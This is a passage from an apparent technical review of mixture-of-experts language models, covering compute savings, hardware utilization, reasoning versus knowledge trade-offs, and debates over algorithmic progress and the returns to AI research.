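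At equal memory, a sparse model can still train on more text than a dense one, four times as much in the example above. *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resources?* (Li, Lo and colleagues, 2025) held total parameters, training compute and the supply of data equal. Sparse models with a suitable share of active parameters still did better, and training on the same text more than once could make up for the limited supply.

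### Why the saving does not stretch the supply of text

A sparse model saves compute mainly by doing less arithmetic on each token, so it needs about as many tokens as the dense model it matches. The results of Abnar and colleagues show why. Compare a dense model with one that runs one expert in 32, each trained in its compute-optimal way:

1. At the same budget, the sparse model's best active size is roughly 2.5 times smaller. It therefore trains on 2.5 times as many tokens, and it reaches a lower loss.
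2. To match only the dense model's loss, it needs about a sixth of the compute.
3. Under the Chinchilla rule, cutting the budget sixfold reduces both the active size and the number of tokens by the square root of six, about 2.45.
4. The number of tokens has risen by a factor of 2.5 and fallen by 2.45, so it is almost unchanged. The active size has fallen about sixfold.

Applied to Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which is dense and has 405 billion parameters, the calculation gives the following result.

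| | Dense Llama 3 | Sparse model with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 68 billion |
| Total parameters | 405 billion | about 2 trillion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 37 | 220 |
| Training FLOPs | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.1 × 10²⁴ |

The sixfold saving comes from runs of at most 10²¹ FLOPs, so the sizes in the right-hand column are only illustrative. Tian and colleagues' allocation formulas also suggest a small saving in training text. For the two models they trained on a trillion tokens, the compute-optimal token count is 30 percent lower for the sparse model than for the dense one, compared with a sevenfold saving in compute.

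A developer who is short of training text can keep more parameters active, giving up some of the compute saving. Muennighoff and colleagues' sparse model had as many active parameters as the dense model it was compared with, and needed only a third as many tokens to match it. Sparse experts can therefore reduce the need for text, though the design that saves the most compute does not.

Training a sparse model also uses up the available text at a smaller compute budget than training a dense one. If only 15 trillion good tokens existed, compute-optimal training would use them all at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs for a dense model and at a sixth of that for the sparse design above. At 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the best sparse model would have 162 billion active parameters and train on 37 trillion tokens, or two and a half passes over the 15 trillion.

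The equal-resource experiments suggest that a few passes over the same text may do little harm, but many passes could hurt sparse models more than dense ones, because sparse models have more parameters to memorise it with. Zoph and colleagues saw similar overfitting when they fine-tuned a sparse model on a small task. When text is very scarce, the best design may therefore be less sparse than scaling laws fitted on fresh text imply.

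### The best sparsity for a given cluster

A FLOP budget treats all FLOPs as equally expensive, but developers pay for chips by the hour. Sarkar and colleagues therefore replaced the FLOP budget with the useful arithmetic that a cluster can deliver:

deliverable FLOPs = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilization.

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that goes into calculations the model requires. Idle time and repeated calculations do not count. The paper's formula also has a factor for time lost to failures, which its main search sets to 1. For 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips over 20 days, the first three factors multiply to 9.95 × 10²³ FLOPs. How much of that goes into training depends on the model's design.

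Their method, MOSAIC, searches for the best design as follows:

1. It lists possible models, which differ in overall size, number of experts, number chosen and expert size.
2. For each model, a hardware simulator tries the possible ways to divide the work among the chips, and predicts the highest utilization that fits in memory.
3. The deliverable FLOPs determine how many tokens the model can train on in the time available.
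4. A scaling law, fitted to about 150 sparse training runs, predicts the loss. The method picks the model with the lowest one.

#### Where the time goes

The simulator relies on timings of individual operations on real chips. One source of delay is small matrices, which chips multiply much less efficiently than large ones. If a chip processes four sequences of 2,048 tokens and the router picks two experts for each token, each expert receives 512 tokens on average when there are 32 experts and 171 when there are 96. Treating the experts' work as one large multiplication would overstate its speed by up to ten times.

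Tokens also have to travel to their experts and back. Spreading experts over more chips helped within a single eight-chip machine but hurt across several machines, because the connections between machines are slower.

Dividing a large model's layers into stages on different chips adds a further delay. Small groups of sequences pass from stage to stage, so later stages wait at the start of each batch and earlier ones wait at the end. In a simple pipeline with p stages and m groups, each chip works for m steps and waits for p − 1. Differences in layout, mainly in how full the pipeline was, changed measured utilization by a factor of up to 3.1.

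Sarkar and colleagues checked the simulator on models with 0.7 billion, 5.4 billion and 18 billion active parameters. Its utilization predictions were off by 9 to 13 percent on average, and it nearly always identified the fastest layouts.

#### What the search found

When only FLOPs were counted, the best sparsity was always the highest that the scaling law covered. But on 512 chips, the sparsest design took 1.70 times as long per useful FLOP as the least sparse, and the design with the smallest experts took 2.66 times as long as the one with the largest. This second slowdown is larger than the compute saving of 1.3 to 1.4 times that earlier experiments found for small experts.

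With 256 chips for 20 days, the search chose a model that runs 2 of 96 routed experts per token, each a quarter of the full size. It has 14.5 billion active parameters out of about 330 billion and would train on 1.42 trillion tokens. Its predicted utilization is 12.4 percent, which gives 1.23 × 10²³ useful FLOPs. A less sparse design with larger experts would deliver 1.94 × 10²³ useful FLOPs in the same time but end with a higher loss, so maximizing utilization does not give the best model.

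Sarkar and colleagues repeated the search for 10 to 40 days and for 128 to 1,024 chips. The best design always left between 91.5 and 96.3 percent of parameters inactive, with no steady trend as the budget grew. Many released models, including DeepSeek-V3, Marin's model and Kimi K3, fall in the same range. This supports the idea that hardware limits explain why open models have stopped becoming much sparser, but the evidence is weak because the 20-day result requires the scaling law to hold at 150 times the compute of the largest run used to fit it.

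#### Four real training runs

To test the rankings, Sarkar and colleagues trained four of the designs on B200 chips. In the table, granularity is the width of a full feed-forward block divided by the width of one expert. The last column compares each run's measured utilization with that of the fastest run.

| Experts chosen | Granularity | Active | Total | Predicted utilization | Measured, relative to fastest |
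|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 128 | 4 | 8.5B | 250B | 14.0% | 0.84 |
| 2 of 128 | 8 | 5.6B | 126B | 11.6% | 0.69 |
| 2 of 32 | 4 | 8.5B | 66B | 21.8% | 0.91 |
| 2 of 32 | 2 | 7.3B | 66B | 23.3% | 1.00 |

The simulator put the four runs in the right order. Which of the two 128-expert models did better also depended on whether the researchers measured FLOPs or chip time. Up to about 10²² FLOPs, the 126-billion-parameter model tended to reach a given loss with fewer FLOPs. Measured in chip time, the 250-billion-parameter model overtook it much earlier, because it used the chips 1.2 times as efficiently. Sarkar and colleagues call this an early validation, and the gap in loss was small. It is also evidence about expert size more than sparsity, because the model that did better in chip time was only slightly sparser.

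The two models with a granularity of 4 give a cleaner test of sparsity because they have the same active size, but one has 128 experts and the other has 32. If the 128-expert model trains on about 340 billion tokens, the published scaling law implies that the 32-expert model would need 1.58 times as many to match it. At the predicted utilizations, the 32-expert model would process 1.56 times as many tokens in the same time, so the two would take almost the same time to train. At the measured utilizations, it would process only 1.08 times as many, so the extra experts would still save a factor of about 1.46 in chip time, which is most of their saving in FLOPs.

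The simulator therefore seems to overestimate the overhead of sparsity in this case, and the best design for a real cluster may be sparser than the one the search found. This calculation relies on the fitted loss law and on speeds from one pair of runs.

The assumed batch size may also have put the sparse designs at a disadvantage. The model chosen for 256 chips uses eight pipeline stages, so 32 pipelines share each batch of 1,024 sequences, and each pipeline processes its 32 sequences in eight groups of four. Without finer scheduling, a chip would work for eight steps and wait for seven. Sarkar and colleagues recommend at least four groups per stage, or 32 in total. Marin's run used 46.1 million tokens per update, according to Dial, 22 times as many as this search assumed. Larger batches would keep long pipelines busier, which would favour models with many total parameters because they are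 harder to fit on a few chips.

The limits that Sarkar and colleagues list include a fixed batch size and fairly basic training software that does little of its communication at the same time as its arithmetic. Their strongest conclusion is that developers should choose the model and its layout on the cluster together. The exact range of sparsity that works best would probably change with different chips or better software.

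### Utilization in Marin's run

Marin's hardware allowed it to spread experts over 64 closely connected chips instead of eight. In Wojdyla's figures, each rack processes 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so each chip holds 65,536 tokens. Each token goes to eight experts as a compressed vector of 3,072 numbers at two bytes each. Each chip therefore sends up to 3.2 gigabytes per layer over the fast links and receives about as much back.

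| | Within a rack | Between racks |
|---|---|---|
| Peak link speed per chip | 900 GB per second | 50 GB per second |
| Time to send the tokens out | 3.6 ms | 64 ms |
| Time to send them out and back | 7 ms | 129 ms |

If routed experts hold 97 percent of the weights, as in the team's earlier design, the chosen experts' arithmetic in the forward pass would take about 13 milliseconds at the chips' peak speed. Within a rack, the software could run much of the communication during that arithmetic. Between racks, communication would take about ten times as long as the arithmetic. The number of chips with fast connections to one another therefore limits how many experts a model can use efficiently.

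Wojdyla reported in September 2026 that the main run reached 21.5 percent utilization. This is consistent with the compute required, since training 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, around a fifth of what 768 such chips could do in 80 days at peak speed. Wojdyla also reported that 3.4 percent of token assignments were dropped, but this figure may not describe the whole run because the team later switched to a different method of exchanging tokens.

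The team could store more parameters only because it kept each expert on a fixed chip, so a model's sparsity can depend on its training software as much as on a scaling law. In October 2026, the Allen Institute for AI released new training software, which Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, describes as a redesigned system meant to train sparse models with trillions of parameters efficiently. The reported speed-up of 2.7 times is relative to the institute's earlier code, as AI Founders' *Ai2's "Trillion-Parameter" MoE Stack Never Trained a Trillion-Parameter Model* (2026) points out. It therefore measures the old software's inefficiency and cannot be multiplied by a saving over dense models. In the benchmark with 1.2 trillion parameters, the routers assigned tokens at random and were not trained. Random assignment spreads tokens fairly evenly, whereas a trained router may overload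 some experts, so a real run could be slower.

### Knowledge and reasoning at equal loss

All these comparisons measure model quality by loss, which is an average over all kinds of text. Two models can therefore have the same loss even if one knows more facts and the other reasons better. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse on some tasks, such as reading comprehension, than denser models with the same loss.

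Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) argued in *Mixture of Parrots* that experts help memorisation more than reasoning. They proved that a model with experts of a certain width cannot solve some problems about graphs (networks of points and connections), however many experts it has, while a slightly wider dense model can. In their experiments, adding experts with the number of active parameters fixed kept improving recall of facts, but the gains in reasoning levelled off. Idle parameters can store facts for use on other tokens, but they do not increase the computation the model can do on each token.

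Comparisons in larger models mostly show the same pattern:

| Comparison | Knowledge | Reasoning or comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Switch-XXL and dense T5-XXL | trivia: 47.5 and 42.9 | SuperGLUE: 87.5 and 89.3 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B and dense 6.9B | TriviaQA: 64.8 and 59.7 | MMLU: 45.0 and 48.2 |
| Ling-mini-beta and dense 6.1B | | BIG-Bench Hard: 35.7 and 48.0 |
| LatentMoE, 6 of 512 experts, and ordinary sparse model | MMLU: 61.06 and 58.95 | mathematics: 63.61 and 64.39 |

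MMLU appears in both columns because it tests both knowledge and reasoning, which makes it poor evidence for either. The difference in mathematics is under one point and could be chance, but the gap on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is much larger. Despite Ling-mini-beta's better average, a developer who cared mostly about difficult reasoning problems would not have achieved the full sevenfold saving.

Sparsity may not be the only cause. Dai and colleagues attributed DeepSeekMoE's low MMLU score to its small attention layers, a design choice separate from sparsity. A sparse model with larger attention layers might lose less on such tasks, but it would need more arithmetic per token.

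Longer reasoning at inference could also make up the difference. A model that writes out intermediate steps runs through all its layers again for each new token, so writing more tokens can compensate for doing less arithmetic on each one. At 2 FLOPs per active parameter per token, Ling-mini-beta can write about 7,100 tokens with the arithmetic that the dense model needs for 1,000. If answers three times as long closed the gap on BIG-Bench Hard, Ling-mini-beta would still use less than half as much arithmetic per answer as the dense model.

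This estimate leaves out the compute needed for attention to earlier tokens, which rises with the length of the answer. The user also waits longer, and the model must have learned to use the additional steps well. Developers have built reasoning models on sparse designs, including Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, so sparsity does not rule out long reasoning. But these models do not show how a dense model with the same pretraining loss would have done. Testing that would require a sparse and a dense model matched on pretraining loss, with the same reasoning training and the same number of FLOPs per answer. Without such a test, a compute multiplier measured by loss is a better guide to the compute needed for knowledge than to the compute needed for reasoning.

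## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over how much progress sparse experts account for

Estimates of how much mixture of experts has raised AI training efficiency range from a constant factor of 2 to a factor of 7 or more that grows with the training budget. The low estimate fits the sparse models of 2023 and earlier, and the high one fits later designs with many small experts. The choice between them affects forecasts, because a gain that grows with the budget would stop growing if budgets stopped growing.

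### The 22,000-fold estimate

The dispute began with *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that all advances in training methods between 2014 and 2023 together improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Later papers usually give the period as 2012 to 2023, the span of the underlying data. The researchers used published and new test results for 231 language models on Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank, an older text collection.

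They added the calendar to the Chinchilla formula for loss. In their version, each passing year multiplies a model's parameters and training tokens by fixed factors, to give an "effective" size and an "effective" amount of data:

N_eff = N · exp(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · exp(b(Y − Y₀)),

where Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and the fit determines a and b. The sum a + b is the yearly growth rate of effective compute due to better methods. It came to one doubling every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

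Under this formula, a year of progress multiplies efficiency by the same factor for small and large models. Ho and colleagues also tried three versions that treated the scaling exponents differently, some of which let the exponents change over time, and these predicted held-out results almost as well. The data therefore do not strongly favour a scale-independent gain. Ho and colleagues warned that their 22,000-fold extrapolation neglects scale dependence, and that their dataset contains no direct evidence of even a 10,000-fold gain.

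Byrnes (2026) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 budgets and 10N times as efficient at 2025 budgets. If developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then only trained larger ones, the method could record a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms had not changed since the switch. A commenter on the post doubts that the method makes this error, because the data include models of many sizes from each year after 2018, which should help separate time from scale, but concedes that the two are so strongly correlated that the results are very noisy.

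### How Gundlach and colleagues divide it up

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the total gain in training efficiency from the gains of individual inventions. They started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and changed one component at a time, such as the activation function, the normalization or the optimizer. No single change improved efficiency by as much as a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Judging by their separate effects, reverting four components of a modern transformer to older versions should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but it reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33.

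Small improvements could not add up to thousands, so the team looked for gains that grow with scale. They trained modern transformers, 2017-style transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. Above a minimum of 1.9, the loss fell with compute C as follows:

- modern transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- 2017-style transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)
- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The two transformer curves are nearly parallel, which means the later refinements improve training efficiency by a roughly constant factor across budgets. The LSTM curve is flatter, so LSTMs fall further behind as budgets grow.

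A second gain that depended on scale came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models and little on more text. Following this advice wasted little compute at the budgets they had studied but much more at larger ones. The Chinchilla paper corrected the advice in 2022.

The paper's 2026 revision combines these gains at a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, its figure for notable models in 2023. The paper gives a combined factor of 2.6 for the third and fourth rows. Because the factors multiply, the last column compares their logarithms.

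| Change | Factor | Grows with the budget? | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | yes | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | yes | 16% |
| Mixture of experts | 2 | no, by assumption | 9% |
| Other tested changes | 1.3 | no | 3% |
| All changes | 3,360 | | 100% |

The 22,000-fold estimate is still 6.5 times the reconstruction. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in their exponents could explain the difference.

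That last possibility is serious because, by the usual formula, their largest transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so they extrapolated the curves by a factor of about 65,000. When they varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 percent in either direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. The difference between crediting sparse experts with a factor of 2 and a factor of 7 is small compared with this uncertainty.

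### The five papers behind the factor of 2

Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture of experts, because routing and load balancing are hard to get right in very small models. They took an upper estimate of 2 from five earlier papers:

- Riquelme and colleagues (2021), who studied image models, reported slightly less than 2.
- He (2024), who designed the layer with up to a million experts, made comparisons at equal FLOPs that suggest substantially less than 2.
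- Li and colleagues (2025), in their comparison at equal resources, found a difference of roughly a factor of 2 in compute.
- Muennighoff and colleagues (2024) reported a larger saving for OLMoE, but without a controlled comparison at equal FLOPs.
- Tay and colleagues (2023) found similar scaling in sparse and dense models, with noisy results.

This evidence only weakly supports a constant gain. Only the last paper bears directly on whether the gain changes with scale, and its results are noisy. Li and colleagues also gave both kinds of model the same total number of parameters, which removes much of the advantage of sparsity.

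A comment on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's post summarising the paper, gives another reason to expect low estimates. It argues that a study will miss part of the saving if it trains one sparse and one dense model as a side experiment, without finding the best amount of training text for each.

An estimate of about 2 is reasonable for its period. Artetxe and colleagues measured a twofold saving over a 13-billion-parameter dense model in 2021. The formula of Tian and colleagues gives a gain of 2.1 times at 10²² FLOPs for a model much like Mixtral, with fairly large experts, a quarter of which run. But by the same formula, even that design's advantage grows by about 11 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, so there is weaker evidence that the value stays near 2 as compute increases.

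### The case for a larger and growing gain

James Tillman made the main challenge in August 2026, in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. He points out that mixture of experts is the largest of the supposedly constant gains in the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, and argues that it belongs with the scale-dependent ones. He cites the 7-fold estimate of Tian and colleagues and the 20-fold estimate of Krajewski and colleagues, both of which rise with the budget.

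The first figure is much better evidence because a test on a trillion tokens supports it, while the 20-fold figure is extrapolated from small runs. Tillman does not choose between them and concludes only that the gain depends strongly on scale and is probably more than twofold.

Gundlach and colleagues cite this note in their revised paper. They accept that better ways of increasing the number of experts may give scale-dependent gains, but reply that these fall outside their period, which ends in 2023. The reply is sound as history. Replacing 2 with 7.2 would raise the total from 3,360 to about 12,100, much closer to the 22,000-fold estimate, but it would credit progress made before 2023 to designs that came later.

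However, the reply does not cover the paper's forecast. One of the paper's charts shows the efficiency of sparse transformers up to 2028 and keeps their advantage over dense ones at a factor of 2 throughout. By 2028 the relevant designs are those of Kimi K3 and its successors, not Mixtral's.

Byrnes starts from the same factor of 2 and raises it to perhaps 3, after a commenter pointed to refinements in DeepSeek-V3. Byrnes then multiplies by less than 1.5 for the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested and by 2 for ones they left out. The total is a less than tenfold gain from all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, or about 30 percent a year.

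As a rough check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small recent model that matches GPT-2's 2019 performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. Cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, software optimization for 2.5 and better data for 8, together a factor of 600. Byrnes chose these factors as plausible values, without measuring them, so they show only that the estimate is possible. Byrnes also disclaims expertise in the subject. With a multiplier of 7 for sparse experts instead of 3, the same calculation gives about 21.

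### Two meanings of scale dependence

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson et al., 2025) also lists mixture of experts among the methods whose benefits depend on scale. Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested several other changes on a model with 165 million parameters. Three that help at any size gave a combined 3.5-fold gain. The team lacked the resources to test a full mixture-of-experts model, so they classified the method based on their reading of the literature.

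They also define "compute-dependent" differently. Josephson uses it for methods that bring little or no benefit in small runs, so a method that already helps in small runs counts as compute-independent even if it helps more in large ones. By that definition, the measurements indicate that sparse experts are compute-independent. Tian and colleagues found savings in runs as small as 10¹⁸ FLOPs, about a ten-thousandth of the 2023 budget that Gundlach and colleagues use.

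The distinction affects how easily researchers can find new methods. If a method works only at great scale, a laboratory must pay for a large run to learn that it works. Sparse experts already show a benefit in small runs, even though those runs understate it. The forecasting researcher Tom Davidson has objected to Josephson's general argument on similar grounds, saying that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Tian and colleagues did this for sparse experts, and the formula they fitted to small runs came close to the multiplier in their trillion-token test.

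Josephson replies that the "small" experiments of leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most researchers can get. This limits who can make such discoveries, but it does not mean that the discoveries require runs at the largest scale.

### How the comparison model changes the rate of progress

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the model that researchers choose for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of sparse transformers, identical in design, whose training budgets grow 4.1-fold each year. The series becomes 63 percent more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but it does not improve at all compared with dense transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that the sparse models are always exactly twice as efficient as dense ones.

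The 63 percent comes from the difference in slope between the LSTM and transformer curves. If budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the paper's rounded exponents give annual growth of 59 percent for the 2017-style transformer and 73 percent for the modern one, so the published figure falls between the two.

The zero depends entirely on the assumption of a constant gain. Redoing the calculation with a growing gain takes three steps:

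1. A 4.1-fold increase is 0.61 of the way to a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale.
2. In the formula of Tian and colleagues, a model that runs 3.1 percent of its experts, with small ones, gains 26 percent on dense models for each tenfold increase in compute.
3. Its yearly gain is therefore 1.26^0.61 = 1.15, or 15 percent.

| Sparse gain per tenfold increase in compute | Yearly progress against the same sparse design | Against dense transformers | Against LSTMs |
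|---|---|---|---|
| None, as Gundlach and colleagues assume | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| 8%, from Krajewski and colleagues | 0% | 5% | 74% |
| 26%, from Tian and colleagues | 0% | 15% | 97% |

The figures in the last column are slightly higher than the product of the two yearly rates because a sparse model with a larger multiplier matches a larger dense run, and LSTMs are further behind at that larger budget.

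The training budget grows in this table while the design stays the same, yet someone measuring against LSTMs could report that efficiency nearly doubles every year. A larger, growing gain from sparse experts therefore corrects one number in the paper but strengthens its main argument, that much apparent progress in algorithms comes from larger training runs. Tillman draws the same conclusion.

The best design already in use is the most useful baseline for predicting what research will add next. By that measure, methods progress only when someone changes the design. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point about forecasts, noting that exponential progress relative to an old algorithm does not guarantee any progress relative to current models.

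### The returns parameter

Forecasters want to know how much more efficient AI software becomes as developers do more research. They summarise this with a returns parameter, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If the parameter is 0.5, for example, cumulative research effort must quadruple for efficiency to double.

Good ideas get harder to find in either case. If the parameter is 1 and the first 1,000 researcher-years brought efficiency to its present level, the next doubling would take another 1,000, the second 2,000, and the third 4,000. A constant number of researchers would still make progress, but each doubling would take them longer than the last.

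The formal version appears in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which adapts a standard economic model of innovation. Efficiency A is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. With research effort R, it improves at a rate of

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β).

The exponent λ measures how strongly discovery responds to effort, and β measures how quickly progress becomes harder as efficiency rises. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, R^λ · A^(−β). For this rate to stay constant, R^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so

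returns parameter = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

In principle, researchers can use the last expression to measure the parameter. It uses current effort instead of cumulative effort, but the two grow at the same rate when effort grows exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues use Ho and colleagues' figure of 3-fold yearly growth in efficiency, assume that research effort also triples each year, and get a parameter of about 1.

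#### From the parameter to self-sustaining progress

The parameter matters most if AI systems start to do much of the research themselves. Better software would then produce more capable AI, which would do more research and improve the software again. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop speeds up without any increase in compute or staff only if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

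- the returns parameter;
- the proportional increase in research effort from a small gain in AI capability;
- the gain in capability from a proportional increase in efficiency.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The third quantity is about 6.5 index points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. With a returns parameter of 1, the loop sustains itself if one more index point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

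Capability rose by 16 points between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's researchers have reported that a recent model made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that report, but even if it is accurate, productivity rose by about 9 percent per point of capability, which is below the threshold. They add that the percentage is probably rising.

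Scale-dependent gains may lower the returns parameter that applies in this calculation at fixed compute, because part of the historical growth in efficiency came from larger runs. They also undermine the figure of 6.5, which assumes that doubling software efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute does.

The next table shows the first effect by dividing several estimates of yearly efficiency growth by two possible growth rates of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite the figures 2.5 and 1.5 from Gundlach and colleagues, and 2.1 comes from the revised reconstruction.

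| Yearly growth in efficiency | Parameter if effort doubles each year | Parameter if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3×, Ho and colleagues | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 2.5×, at the largest budgets | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 2.1×, revised reconstruction | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 1.5×, at small budgets | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If the value in the lower right corner applied and nothing else changed, one more index point would have to raise research effort by about 42 percent instead of 15.

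### What would happen to progress with fixed compute

The steady refinement of sparse experts is some evidence that useful ideas remain. Smaller experts in 2024 and NVIDIA's compressed experts in 2026 each brought a substantial further reduction in compute through a change of design, without a larger budget. But each halving of the activation ratio now reduces compute less than the one before, so any future gains of similar size will probably have to come from other changes.

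Developers would have gained part of the benefit of sparsity even if their training compute had not grown. In the formula of Tian and colleagues, activating 3.1 percent of the experts instead of a quarter, with small experts in both cases, raises efficiency 2.4-fold at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 4-fold at 10²⁴, though the figure for 10²⁴ is a long extrapolation. On a logarithmic scale, a laboratory limited to 10²⁰ FLOPs would get about three fifths of the benefit available at 10²⁴.

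The fixed-compute share looks smaller for software as a whole. Forethought uses the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which extended to the compute budgets of 2025 and gave a total efficiency gain of about 21,400-fold. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the total gain was only 155-fold. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of this smaller gain came from the switch to transformers.

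#### A model in which progress stalls

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of dependence on scale. In the usual model, capability is efficiency times training compute, A × T, so better algorithms can always make up for a lack of compute. In the alternative, capability is

min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose T stays at 100 while research keeps improving A:

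| Efficiency A | Usual model, A × T | Scale-dependent model, min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

In this scenario, once A passes 100, further ideas have no effect until someone builds more chips, so automated researchers could produce excellent algorithms and be unable to use them.

By contrast, the measured compute saving from sparse experts is smaller in small runs but does not disappear. If the ceiling that Tian and colleagues built into their formula is real, a laboratory with fixed compute would still eventually run out of gains from this technique.

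Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why scale may be less necessary than it has seemed. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because growing budgets led them to look for such methods. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as many academic groups already do. The history of sparse experts fits this explanation. Developers pursued lower activation ratios when they could buy memory for trillions of parameters, and with fixed hardware they might have put that effort into something else.

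#### Larger runs may reveal new methods

Scale dependence can also make a forecaster more optimistic. Forethought compares two views of how research works. In the first, researchers draw ideas from a single pool, and each idea is worth the same whenever they find it. In the second, larger training runs open new pools of ideas. A method that gives a 3-fold gain today might give a 100-fold gain at a future budget, and a gain that large is easy to notice even in a careless experiment.

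In the second picture, past progress at fixed compute is a poor guide to the future. A laboratory that stopped increasing its budget at 10³² FLOPs might have many unexplored methods that do not help at 10²⁷. Tillman therefore holds that scale dependence can support arguments for or against rapid improvement in software alone. The argument for it is more speculative because nobody has observed the methods it relies on, while the slowdown follows directly from measured gains.

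The same reasoning affects proposals to limit AI development. One proposal would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOPs and also restrict research, because the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOPs would fit under the cap in about four years, compared with about eleven at the 1.5-fold rate for small budgets. Tillman concludes that a cap alone would work better than its proponents expect. By the same logic, a plan that kept increasing compute while trying to hold back algorithms would work worse, because each larger run would make good methods easier to find.

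### Why sparse experts cannot fix the parameter

Estimating the returns parameter requires a measure of research effort as well as a history of the compute multiplier, and nobody has published how much research effort went into sparse experts. Papers list their authors but rarely the compute spent on experiments, and failed projects usually leave no record. Marin's public log is an exception, but it covers only one project.

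In the worked split from the 2025 scaling laws, for example, the multiplier rose from 2.1 to 11.5. Design changes contributed a factor of 3.4, and a larger budget contributed the remaining factor of 1.6. The next table gives the returns parameter that each reading would imply for three hypothetical increases in cumulative research on sparse models.

| Increase in cumulative effort | Counting design changes only | Counting the larger budget too |
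|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10× | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 100× | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The answer varies about sixfold depending on the assumptions about effort, and by a factor of 1.4 depending on whether the budget is counted. Better scaling laws could settle whether to count the budget, but they would not resolve the larger uncertainty about effort.

Sparse experts are also an unrepresentative sample because they succeeded. A fair estimate would include the effort spent on ideas that developers abandoned, which would lower the parameter. But a technique that is running out of gains can give too low a value if researchers are moving on to something better. For example, changes unrelated to Kimi K3's expert layers seem to have produced more than half of its efficiency gain over Kimi K2.

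Total research effort is not well measured either. Cunningham and colleagues found estimates of 2-fold to 3-fold yearly growth in staff at leading companies and about 3.3-fold growth in the supply of AI chips. They also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models, but they found no data on how much companies spend running AI models to help with research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal use of coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI systems now supply much of the effort, a parameter based on the growth in human researchers would be too high.

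Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish data including their spending on staff, experiments and AI assistance over time. They also ask for estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales, which would separate the value of new methods from that of larger runs.
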